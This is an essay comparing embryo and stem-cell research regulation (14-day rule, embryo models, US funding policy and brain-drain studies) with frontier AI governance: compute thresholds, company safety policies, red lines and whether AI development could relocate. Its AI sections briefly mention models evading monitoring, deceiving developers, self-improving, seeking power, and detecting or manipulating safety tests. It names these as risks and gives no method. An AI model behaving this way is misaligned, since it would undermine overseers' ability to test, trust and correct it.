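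Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, made a related criticism with Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015). They argue that the scientists at Asilomar in 1975 reduced genetic engineering to a problem of laboratory safety, which they knew how to manage, and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people. They also reject the common idea that science moves first and law has to catch up, because that idea lets scientists decide the future and leaves everyone else to adjust.

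Congress was not going to write rules in 2005, so someone else had to. Citizens could also overrule the experts, as legislators did in the states that banned the research. The Nuffield council's *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026) brought together more than 100 people to consider the limit before the council reached its conclusion, which answers part of Hurlbut's complaint. Smajdor's objection suggests that the summit does not fully answer the complaint, since the participants still had to rely on scientists to tell them what longer experiments would achieve.

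### An embryo model is not an embryo

While the argument over days went on, other laboratories found a way to study the same weeks of development without an embryo. They start with hESCs or iPSCs and adjust the conditions until the cells arrange themselves into something like an early embryo. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported human models, made without sperm, egg or womb, that after about eight days resembled a 14-day embryo and the tissues that would surround it.

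Most embryo laws do not apply to embryo models, because legislators defined an embryo by how it is created or by its capacity to become a person. The models are grown from cultured cells and, as far as anyone knows, cannot develop into a baby. The HFEA's position is that British law does not cover them. A limit counted in days does not work well either, because a model's eight days in a dish may correspond to 14 days of normal development, and its cells may already have spent years in culture.

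The ISSCR has tried three ways of setting a limit on embryo models. In 2016 it asked for special review of any structure with "human organismal potential". That is probably the right moral question, but the only sure way to answer it would be to put the model in a womb, which everyone agrees nobody should do. In 2021 the society switched to a distinction that scientists can observe. "Integrated" models, which include the supporting tissues as well as the embryo proper, needed the same review as embryos, while simpler ones did not. Researchers could keep integrated models only for as long as the experiment required. In August 2025 the society dropped the distinction, as the simpler models grew more complex. It now wants all three-dimensional models to have a scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight, and forbids anyone to put one in a womb or grow one to the point where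 it might survive.

Countries have responded to embryo models differently. Australia's regulators decided that their law's broad definition already covered iBlastoids, which are models made from reprogrammed skin cells, so laboratories there need a licence. France's 2021 law requires scientists to declare projects involving embryo models and adds criminal penalties. Willows (2026), in *Embryo research and stem cells in France*, considers what the next revision might change. Britain has had a voluntary code since 2024. Starr (2026), in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*, describes a new ethical framework from Naomi Moris and colleagues, so scientists are still debating what a rule should be based on.

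### Counting operations

Training compute appeals to AI legislators for the same reason that a limit in days appealed to Warnock. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can check it afterwards from the chips used and the hours they ran. A model's abilities are much harder to predict. So the EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 sets one at 10^26.

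In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the leading developer Anthropic, published company data on training compute in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year needed fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A limit set at that line would therefore miss them. Kaplan credits better algorithms for the lower compute. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute. He added that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had already fallen outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 line, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

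SB 53 still applies to a company that has trained even one model above the threshold. But its duties for particular models, such as a report on each new release, do not apply to models below the threshold, which may make up much of what the company sells.

The embryo rule misses embryo models in much the same way. In both cases legislators used a countable stand-in for something hard to measure, and scientists then reached that thing by a route the count did not cover. The embryo rule is easier to repair, because the count still works for real embryos, whose streak appears at about 14 days now as it did in 1984, and legislators could deal with models by writing a second rule. In AI, the link between compute and ability is changing. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take about 10^25 in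 two years, so lowering the limit tenfold would make up for about two years of this change.

Anthropic wants to lower the threshold anyway. In June 2026 it proposed that governments cover developers whose models need more than 10^25 operations and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research (Anthropic, 2026). It conceded that governments may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities instead. McCandlish expects the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes it trains more efficiently. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a bill that Anthropic had drafted with the same 10^25 line. He predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The June framework would exempt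 small companies until they passed its revenue or spending limit.

The disclosure also weakens plans for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing facilities. backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that such plans assume dangerous models need clusters big enough to watch, and that this may soon stop being true. A reply points out that Anthropic said "most" of its models, so the strongest may have used more.

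In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass one until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Loss accounts for better algorithms, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success. Three successive Claude models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may carry its own safety risks. He would combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they evade monitoring and how much of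 the development work AI does itself. He would also let independent evaluators into the laboratories.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' own safety frameworks start from capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to say in advance what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In September 2023, Anthropic had already published a policy that matched levels of capability to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

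Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still names thresholds. Some cover models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, or do the work of the few specialists who could design new ones. Another covers models that might sabotage a company that relies on them. The threshold for automated research comes closest to a number. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution plausibly doubled the pace of progress, so that two years' progress took one. If compute and algorithms together normally make training nine times more effective in a year, the threshold would be an increase of about 81 times in a year.

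In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to meet its full safety standards regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own. It cites a collective action problem: if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. In exchange it added regular risk reports with outside review, and it keeps some commitments that apply only when it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

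OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

The economic reasoning is sound, but the public can't rely much on a promise that a company withdraws as it becomes expensive to keep. Stem cell scientists were also in a race, yet Brivanlou's group still stopped. Criminal law held its rivals in Cambridge to the same limit, and any other group that went further would have had to persuade a journal's editors to publish the work, so outsiders kept the terms roughly equal. AI companies fund themselves, publish what they choose and answer to no common employer or journal. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that its recommendations would work best if third parties governed every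 frontier developer.

Hurlbut's criticism also applies with more force to AI, because AI developers choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and sell the product, whereas the Academies' panel wrote rules for other people's laboratories.

### Red lines

Some scientists want limits that no company could adjust. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its developers. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. That deadline is weeks away, and no agreement appears close. In June, the AI company Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause development if systems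 start improving themselves faster than society can manage, according to Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026).

Like the 14-day rule, these proposals are absolute, but most of them set limits that can't be measured by counting. Laboratory records show whether an embryo was 13 or 15 days old. Deception and self-improvement come in degrees, and companies already use models to help build their successors, so people would argue about whether anyone had crossed the line. Testing may not settle the argument because, according to Anthropic's policy, models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

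Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Officials would have to forecast this harm rather than count it after a disaster, and a developer facing a blocked release would have a strong reason to dispute the forecast.

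## Did the research and the researchers leave the United States?

Officials who want to limit a technology have to forecast the losses a limit will cause as well as the harm it might prevent. Opponents usually predict that the work will move to a country without the limit. American scientists said this about stem cells in 2001, and newspapers repeated it for years. Unlike many predictions in the stem cell fights, researchers could later check this one by counting things such as published papers and scientists who moved. Several groups did so, and their results seem to conflict, mostly because they counted different things in different years.

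### The scientist who left

Roger Pedersen, a biologist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had raced James Thomson to grow the first human embryonic stem cells and lost. When NIH invited applications in 2000 for grants to study such cells, he was the first American to apply, according to the Chicago Tribune report *A refreshing change of climate* (Manier, 2007). That autumn he spent a short sabbatical in Cambridge, England, while Parliament was debating stem cell research. He offered to help Sir Keith Peters, who ran the University of Cambridge's clinical school and was taking part in the debate. Peters replied, "You could come here." Pedersen told Vaughan (2012), a writer at Stanford's stem cell institute, that he took this for a joke because he still expected to get the NIH grant.

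On 12 April 2001 NIH phoned to tell him that it had suspended his application. All his stem cell money now came from a University of California program that matched contributions from Geron, the company that had also paid for Thomson's work. That money was enough to run the laboratory, but he feared that Geron would lose interest because he could not derive cells from cloned human embryos, which was what the company most wanted. UCSF had also halted some of his embryo work because nobody could tell whether NIH's contribution to the university's overheads meant that even privately funded experiments had to take place off campus.

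He announced his move to Cambridge on 16 July 2001, more than three weeks before Bush's speech, so the 2001 funding policy cannot have driven him out. He was reacting to the suspended grant and the uncertainty around it. Britain also recruited him. Its Medical Research Council, which distributes public money for medical science, rushed through a grant under a scheme that offered up to £1 million without requiring a detailed research proposal.

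Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001), published four days after the announcement, quoted Lawrence Goldstein, a cell biologist in San Diego, who thought an exodus was possible if federal money was unavailable for years. The Medical Research Council said it had already brought one stem cell researcher from Harvard to Oxford and that several others had approached it. A year later, the magazine's *Stem-cell exile raises hopes* (2002) reported "no stampede". Pedersen wanted to hire more Americans but noted that the first federal grants for hESC research had reached American laboratories that June.

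Few Americans could have afforded to follow Pedersen. He told Manier that his pay had fallen by about half, a loss he could partly cover from retirement savings. By 2007 he was competing for recruits with Harvard, which had private donors, and Californian universities, which had state money. Manier's article describes a "brain trickle". Pedersen returned to the United States in 2018, according to the Cambridge Stem Cell Institute's obituary, *Announcement of Roger Pedersen*.

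His departure mattered more as an argument than as a loss of talent. Vaughan writes that the threat of losing other scientists helped drive the campaign for Proposition 71, California's stem cell funding measure. His move, which Bush's policy did not cause, therefore helped produce the largest state response to that policy. People also readily assumed that other departures were political. When Catherine Verfaillie, the director of a stem cell institute in Minnesota, announced that she was going to Europe, American Medical News' *Stem cell researcher heads to Europe* (2005) explained that her reasons were personal. She had made her name with adult bone marrow cells, which the policy did not restrict.

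### An early gap

Anecdotes about researchers who leave omit the much larger number who stay, so social scientists turned to publications. Owen-Smith and McCormick's *An international gap in human ES cell research* (2006) reported that the United States was falling behind. They read 1,392 articles on the subject from November 1998 to the end of 2004 and found that only 132 had used or derived hESCs in an experiment. From 2002, foreign papers outnumbered American ones by more than chance would explain. In the subset whose journals they ranked, 32 papers were American, 53 foreign and 23 international collaborations.

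Some of their other findings were more reassuring. American papers appeared in more prominent journals on average. Twenty-one of the 50 institutions that published their first hESC paper in 2004 were in the United States, so new American groups were still entering the field at about the same rate as foreign ones. Owen-Smith and McCormick wrote that "the sky is not falling" but that a storm was on its way unless federal funding expanded.

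Two-thirds of the papers relied on lines from Wisconsin, and only 19 of the 132 used or derived a line that NIH had not approved. Most researchers in the field worldwide, including those not subject to American rules, were still working with cells that NIH would fund research on. The shortage of approved lines therefore probably explains little of the gap before 2005. The late arrival of federal grants and the general uncertainty seem more likely causes.

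But the gap alone is weak evidence that any American policy caused it. Owen-Smith and McCormick compared the United States with the rest of the world combined. Other governments were spending more on science of every kind, and the American share of many fields was falling for reasons unrelated to embryos. Isolating the effect of Bush's policy requires an estimate of what American scientists would have published without it.

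### Estimating what would have happened

Difference-in-differences is a standard way to make such an estimate. It compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group. The figures below are invented.

| Papers per year | Before the policy | After the policy | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, embryonic cells | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
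| American, comparison field | 100 | 200 | 2.0 times |
| Foreign, embryonic cells | 100 | 240 | 2.4 times |
| Foreign, comparison field | 100 | 300 | 3.0 times |

American work on embryonic cells grew by 20 percent, from 100 papers to 120, while American work in the comparison field doubled. If embryonic work would also have doubled without the policy, it would have reached 200 papers, so the policy left it 40 percent short despite the growth. The method is named for subtracting one gain from the other, here 20 minus 100, which gives a shortfall of 80 papers.

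Part of that shortfall could have nothing to do with the United States, because embryonic cells may have been the less popular subject. In the foreign rows, embryonic work also fell short of its comparison field, reaching 80 percent of the expected level (2.4 divided by 3.0). American embryonic work reached 60 percent. Dividing 60 by 80 gives 75 percent, so the shortfall specific to the United States is 25 percent.

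This method works only if the comparison field is a good guide to what would have happened without the policy. If that field boomed for reasons specific to it, the method will attribute to the policy a shortfall that the policy did not cause.

### A slow start, then a recovery

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, applied this method to the 2001 funding policy. They started with 16 key hESC papers that NIH listed in a report of June 2001, just before the speech. They counted the later papers, through 2007, that cited any of the 16, treating them as research that built on the early discoveries. They assigned each paper to a country by its corresponding author's address.

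Furman and colleagues compared stem cell research with RNA interference, a natural process in which short pieces of RNA switch off particular genes. American scientists had made the breakthrough in that field in 1998, the same year as Thomson's, and biologists considered it about as important. No government had singled it out for special rules. Laboratories could not easily switch between the two fields, so scientists discouraged by the stem cell rules were unlikely to move into RNA interference and inflate its figures. Furman and colleagues also adjusted for each key paper's popularity and for its age, since scientists tend to cite a paper most in its first few years.

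American follow-on work fell an estimated 35 to 40 percent short of the expected level from 2001 to 2007. The estimated shortfall was 51 percent in 2001, 59 percent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. It was largest in 2003 and no longer detectable by 2007.

The recovery was uneven. Scientists at the 25 leading American research universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely. Those at other institutions started falling behind in 2001 and had only partly recovered by 2007. Furman and colleagues attribute this mainly to private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, but most universities could not raise that much. State money cannot have started the recovery, because little of it had reached laboratories by 2004.

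American scientists also found partners abroad. The number of papers coauthored by American and foreign scientists dropped in 2001 and then showed no further effect of the policy, while papers with only American authors were affected more. A scientist in Boston could contribute to an experiment on a new cell line in Israel or Britain, where a colleague's grant paid for the restricted part.

The estimated drop for 2001 is hard to attribute to Bush's speech. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so most papers from 2001 reported work begun before the speech in August. They answer that the 2000 election had already made the field's future uncertain, and they admit that this uncertainty, or something else they could not observe, may have caused some of the drop. I think such an early drop looks even less like a response to policy because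 the NIH guidelines of August 2000 had been encouraging.

RNA interference is also an imperfect comparison. Nearly three-quarters of the key papers in that field had an American corresponding author, compared with five of the 16 hESC papers. If scientists tend to build on the work of people nearby, Americans would have had an advantage in RNA interference whatever Bush's policy. Furman and colleagues reply that before 2001 Americans wrote a similar share of the follow-on papers in both fields. They also found a similar drop and recovery when they used ordinary papers from the same journals as the comparison instead.

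### Why a later count found almost no loss

Vakili and colleagues reached a much less alarming conclusion in 2015. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of scientific articles, and found 1,847 hESC papers from 1999 to 2010. They compared each country's share of these papers with its share of other stem cell papers and its share of papers on RNA interference.

| Share of the world's papers (percent) | hESCs | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
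|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34 | 31 | 34 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Israel | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Japan | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Italy | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| All ten restrictive countries | 11 | 27 | 25 |
| All 34 permissive countries | 54 | 41 | 37 |

The figures for other stem cells go back to 1980, but starting them in 1999 changes none of them by more than two points. The American share of the world's published hESC research was about what one would expect from the American record in the other two fields. Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total, apart from a brief lag at the start.

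The countries with restrictive laws or strong cultural resistance did much worse. Germany had half its usual share and Italy a quarter. Private donors could not make up the difference there, because many of the rules were legal limits rather than funding conditions. The comparison is imperfect because Vakili and colleagues had to decide which countries to call restrictive, and they kept each in one category for the whole period even if its law changed. Countries that passed strict laws may also have had fewer scientists who wanted to do the work. But the 16-point gap is large, and the same countries held 25 percent of RNA interference research, so they had plenty of capable biologists.

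Permissive laws did not guarantee success either. Britain had the most permissive of the major systems but gained only two points on its usual share, while Israel and Singapore quadrupled theirs from a low base.

Vakili's and Furman's results can be reconciled, because an early delay barely affects a total for the decade, which consists almost entirely of papers from the years after the recovery began. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 hESC papers from the first five years after Thomson's breakthrough, and Furman and colleagues found the deepest shortfall in the last part of that period. If Americans would normally have written 34 percent of those 42 papers, about 14, but had written none, their share of all 1,847 papers would have dropped by less than one percentage point.

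The two groups also define the field differently. An article on mouse embryos that cites Thomson's paper counts in Furman's figures but probably not in Vakili's. Peter Löser, a German researcher who has tracked the field for years, has suggested that this difference explains the whole dispute. By his account, the United States seems to decline if one counts papers that cite Thomson and to hold its place if one counts papers that derive or use the cells. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) again reported a steady, high American contribution. The definition cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Owen-Smith and McCormick counted only papers that used or derived the cells and still found a gap. Their count stopped at the end of 2004, when the recovery had barely started.

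The result also depends on the comparison field. When Furman and colleagues used other stem cell research, a significant American shortfall remained only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this version because scientists could move between the two kinds of work, and many laboratories did both. Nobody knows whether this overlap made the damage look larger or smaller overall. If people switched from human embryonic cells to mouse cells, they would have inflated the comparison field and exaggerated the damage. If laboratories that lost their hESC projects also did less mouse work, the comparison field would have declined too, hiding some of the damage.

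I think the delay was real, although its size is uncertain, and it happened while the worldwide field was still small. A patient hoping for a treatment might care more about a delay of two or three years than about which country later published the most papers. It is unclear how much any treatment was delayed, because laboratories abroad kept working.

### The work the policy was aimed at

Totals can also hide a loss in one part of a field. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, used keywords to sort 993 hESC papers from 1998 to 2008 into derivation, differentiation (in which the cells turn into specialized tissue), and medical uses. Fewer than a tenth of the papers dealt with derivation, and more than 60 percent dealt with differentiation.

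The American share of differentiation papers rose throughout. The American share of derivation papers fell from 25 percent in 1998 to 2001 to 14 percent in 2002 to 2005, then recovered to 27 percent in 2006 to 2008. China and Britain each gained about 17 points while the American share was falling. These shares rest on very few papers, with only two American derivation papers in the first period and five in the second. The keywords used to identify derivation papers, such as "in vitro fertilization" and "clone cells", were also imprecise. Papers are a poor measure of cell lines too, since one group can announce many lines at once, as Melton's did at Harvard.

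Even so, the pattern fits the rule's purpose. Bush set the cutoff so that the prospect of grants would not encourage anyone to make new lines, and for about four years it seems to have had some success inside the United States. But derivation increased abroad over the same period. It is unclear whether the policy reduced the number of embryos that scientists destroyed worldwide, and the publication counts cannot settle the question.

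American scientists who kept deriving lines mostly did so with foreign colleagues. Moon and Cho found foreign co-authors on 26 of the 37 American derivation papers, about 70 percent, compared with under 40 percent for the other two kinds of hESC work and 23 percent for RNA interference. Vakili and colleagues found that Americans also chose partners according to the laws of the partners' countries. In hESC research they worked with scientists in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields. Vakili and colleagues also found that South Korea, Spain and other permissive countries had become strong in the field in their own right, and they cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance as an opportunity.

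One example of delay is a project at Pedersen's former laboratory at UCSF. His colleagues carried on under Susan Fisher in a shopping center, away from equipment bought with federal grants. They derived the first reported lines grown on human cells instead of mouse cells, an important step toward safe transplants. Then a storm cut off the power. The campus had electricity, but moving the cells there could have put the university's federal funding at risk. "We had to watch while they slowly died," Fisher says in Technology Networks' *Nobel Prize Rockets Stem Cell Program to New Heights*. The team lost two years. In a count of papers, that loss would appear only as a later publication.

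### Where scientists said they would go

Surveys of scientists suggested more emigration than occurred. In September and October 2005, Aaron Levine wrote to 1,033 stem cell scientists at American universities and medical institutes and received 365 usable replies. In *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, Levine (2006) reported that 34 percent of the laboratory heads who replied thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21 percent of laboratory heads in a similar survey of 1,029 biomedical scientists in less controversial fields.

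That difference is poor evidence of a coming exodus. Levine asked whether scientists would leave their institution, and most American scientists who change jobs stay in the country. "Likely" meant a score of six or more on a ten-point scale, which is much easier to give than it is to move a laboratory and perhaps lose a year of work. Only about a third of the scientists replied, and those most upset about the policy may have been the most likely to reply. The sample also included people who worked only on adult stem cells, which Bush did not restrict.

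State policies did seem to affect the answers. Laboratory heads in states with restrictive stem cell laws scored about one point higher on the ten-point scale than their age, tenure and field would predict. Among those who used or expected to use hESCs, 89 percent put California among their top three choices. But when Levine asked laboratory heads to choose the most important factor in a move, 37 percent chose the strength of their potential collaborators, and only 15 percent chose state funding. This helps explain why established centers kept their scientists.

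Among postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, 21 percent of those in stem cell science named another country as their preferred destination, compared with 7 percent in other fields. Levine attributes this mostly to the larger number of foreign students in stem cell laboratories, some of whom presumably planned to go home anyway. The later article *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* (2010) partly supports this explanation. It reports that China's appeal to American scientists was largely limited to members of the Chinese diaspora and extended across biomedical fields. But it also reports that permissive policies predicted which countries stem cell scientists preferred, and that Singapore appealed more specifically to stem cell scientists.

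### Where they went

Scientists list their employers' addresses on their papers, so a large collection of papers can be used to trace who moved. Economists used MEDLINE, a large database of medical research, to track American life scientists this way from 1998 to 2008. For each year, they compared a scientist's addresses in the two years before with those in the two years after. They counted people as human embryonic stem cell (hESC) scientists if the title or abstract of one of their papers mentioned both stem cells and human embryos, and compared them with life scientists who had never published on stem cells or worked with anybody who had.

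Until 2002, hESC scientists who moved were no more likely to go abroad than other scientists who moved. In 2003 the share of hESC movers going abroad jumped, but it soon fell back, and after 2005 it was lower than in other fields. The jump was within the margin of error, so it may have been chance. Even if it was real, it lasted about a year and involved few people.

California's effect was clearer. Among hESC scientists who moved to another city, the chance of choosing California rose from 5 percent in 2003 to 12 percent in 2006, then returned to about 7 percent, the usual level for life scientists. Those already in California also became less likely to leave. Moves abroad fell as moves to California rose, which suggests that some people who would have gone to Britain or Singapore went to California instead. The numbers are again small, and other changes in California's biotechnology industry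 could also have drawn scientists there. Lawsuits held up almost all of the state's money until 2006, so scientists seem to have moved partly because funding had been promised.

However, most of the geographic change did not require anybody to move. Stem cell scientists already tended to live in states that supported the research, and those who moved were no more likely to choose supportive states than movers in other fields. Vakili and colleagues found that publications from five states that began funding the research early, including California and Massachusetts, grew rapidly from about 2007, while publications from states without funding declined. California eventually produced 30 percent of American hESC papers and Massachusetts 12 percent. A university in Ohio could publish a smaller share of the field's papers without any professors leaving, if its professors worked on something else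 and California's hired more students.

### What no one can count

The evidence suggests that American hESC research was delayed, that more of it took place in a few states, and that collaboration abroad increased, but that very few researchers emigrated. These findings come from studies of published papers and the people who wrote them, so they could easily miss research that never began.

Pedersen called this the "invisible brain drain". Many young researchers had told him that the field looked so uncertain after Bush's decision that they chose a less controversial area of medicine. He had an interest in the argument and was relying on memory, but the claim is plausible. A graduate student who chose an hESC laboratory in 2002 had to commit several years to a subject whose funding depended on the next election. If she chose cancer genetics instead, the economists who traced addresses would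 have counted her among the ordinary life scientists they compared hESC scientists with. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that their method is very poor at detecting scientists who go into unrelated fields.

The steady arrival of new American institutions in Owen-Smith and McCormick's data is some evidence against a large loss of this kind. But an institution needs only one interested professor to publish its first paper, and that paper doesn't show how many students turned the professor down. An address-based study of people leaving the United States also has no record of foreign scientists who might have come to America but went to Singapore or stayed at home.

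It is even harder to say what happened in companies. Fewer than 3 percent of the hESC scientists in the address study worked for a business, and businesses often have reasons not to publish. Levine suggested in 2008 that some American scientists had moved into the private sector, which could make the country look less productive than it was. Investors may also have stayed away because of the political fight, or simply because treatments were so distant. Vakili and colleagues left patents, licensing and drug development for others to study. None of these counts would include an American company that never raised the money to start, or the products it might have made.

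## Would frontier AI development move if one country restricted it?

American hESC research fell behind for a few years and then caught up, and very few scientists emigrated. People once predicted that restricting stem cell research in one country would only drive it abroad, and they now predict the same about AI. AI development could move if an American company trained its next model in another country, or if it obeyed the restriction and lost its lead to a foreign competitor. Moving a company's computing would probably take years, but if a company stopped, a competitor might overtake it within months.

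### Who pays

Bush could slow hESC research by withholding money because NIH paid for most academic biology and very few hESC scientists worked for companies. Frontier AI, by contrast, is funded by private companies. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, Google up to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total for the four at $720 billion to $740 billion, and *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives up to $828 billion for five companies. Some of this money pays for things other than frontier models, including Amazon's warehouses and data center capacity for ordinary business customers.

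The federal budget for AI research outside defense was about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025 (Griffin, 2026, *AI Startups Raised $242 Billion in One Quarter*). In 2021, a national commission had recommended that it reach $32 billion by 2026. NITRD, the federal coordinating program that keeps the official tally, includes AI work inside projects mainly about something else, so $3.3 billion is probably a generous count. The four companies spent that much about every day and a half in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in a single round early that year.

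A condition on federal AI grants would therefore bind university researchers and barely affect the companies. The government can also set terms for anyone who uses the public computing it supplies. Buntz (2026) reports in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* that the White House's fiscal 2027 budget request includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised $5 billion for AI in science at a House hearing in January 2026, according to Scientific American. A university physicist might accept almost any terms for a share of that money, but a company that spends more than $1.2 billion on its own equipment every few days doesn't need to.

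The federal government can influence AI companies through procurement, but it is only one customer. The market is projected to total $2.52 trillion worldwide this year, according to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*, so a developer could afford to give up federal sales if the terms were bad enough.

The government may have more influence through land and permits than through grants, because a company waiting for a site and a power connection has a stronger reason to accept safety conditions than one that has never applied for a grant. In a January 2025 order, Biden offered federal sites for AI data centers on condition that developers secure them and help assess the national security risks of the models trained there. Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with one that speeds up permits.

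### What a company would have to take with it

Moving frontier AI training abroad would be harder than moving stem cell research was. An American who wanted to work on a new stem cell line abroad needed a colleague there with an incubator, and could ship the cells in a flask. Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, in buildings with their own cooling plants and enough electricity for a city. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data center services company Introl, reports that Nvidia head Jensen Huang has said American data centers take three years to build. Elon Musk's xAI fitted out its first Colossus data center in Memphis in about four months, but it used an empty factory that was already there.

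People would be the easiest part to move. Roger Pedersen lost about half his pay when he left San Francisco for Cambridge, whereas an AI company could transfer its researchers and keep paying them. Investors can also fund a foreign laboratory as readily as an American one. However, money already spent stays behind. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to data centers, leases and energy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*), and a company that left would still owe rent on its leases.

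A government worried that AI developers would relocate could write its limits as conditions for selling in its market. A rule on where companies may train models gives them a reason to go elsewhere, but a rule on what they may sell to Americans applies wherever they train them. Such conditions would not restrict a model that the developer used only internally, for example to do its own research.

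American companies would also need their government's cooperation to move AI training abroad. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. American export rules can cover these chips because TSMC's factories depend on American technology. If the American government limited training at home, it could also refuse to license chips for replacement sites abroad. No government had comparable control over stem cell laboratories. But the government would have to choose to use this power, and since 2025 it has mostly encouraged chip sales to friendly countries such as the Gulf states.

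Whether development moves probably depends most on how long the restriction is expected to last. If Congress halted large training runs for a year, the halt would end before most companies could build a new site abroad, so they would wait and lobby. If the halt looked permanent, they would first build their next data centers abroad, and their research staff might follow.

### How much computing China has

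China is the most likely place for a competitor to catch up. AI development takes place in only a handful of countries, and *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the United States and China far ahead of the rest. Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap between the two.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate how much heat its cooling units could remove, and therefore how much power its computers could draw, which came to 286 megawatts. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside, and concluded that about 113,000 are running. Together these do the work of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though the true figure could be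 anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Comparing single sites is imperfect, because a country could have many medium-sized data centers and no giant one. But sales figures suggest that the national gap is large too. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, the main type at Horinger, by the end of March 2026. At Epoch's conversion rate, they equal about 690,000 H100s, or roughly 60 percent of Colossus 2 alone. This leaves out other Chinese chips and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented abroad.

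China has plenty of land and electricity. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), from a state newspaper, describes a new campus in Inner Mongolia with a planned capacity of two gigawatts and calls it the world's largest single AI computing facility. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch's search, which found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, neither of them this one. However, the newspaper's figure is for the finished campus. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips in the same region, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

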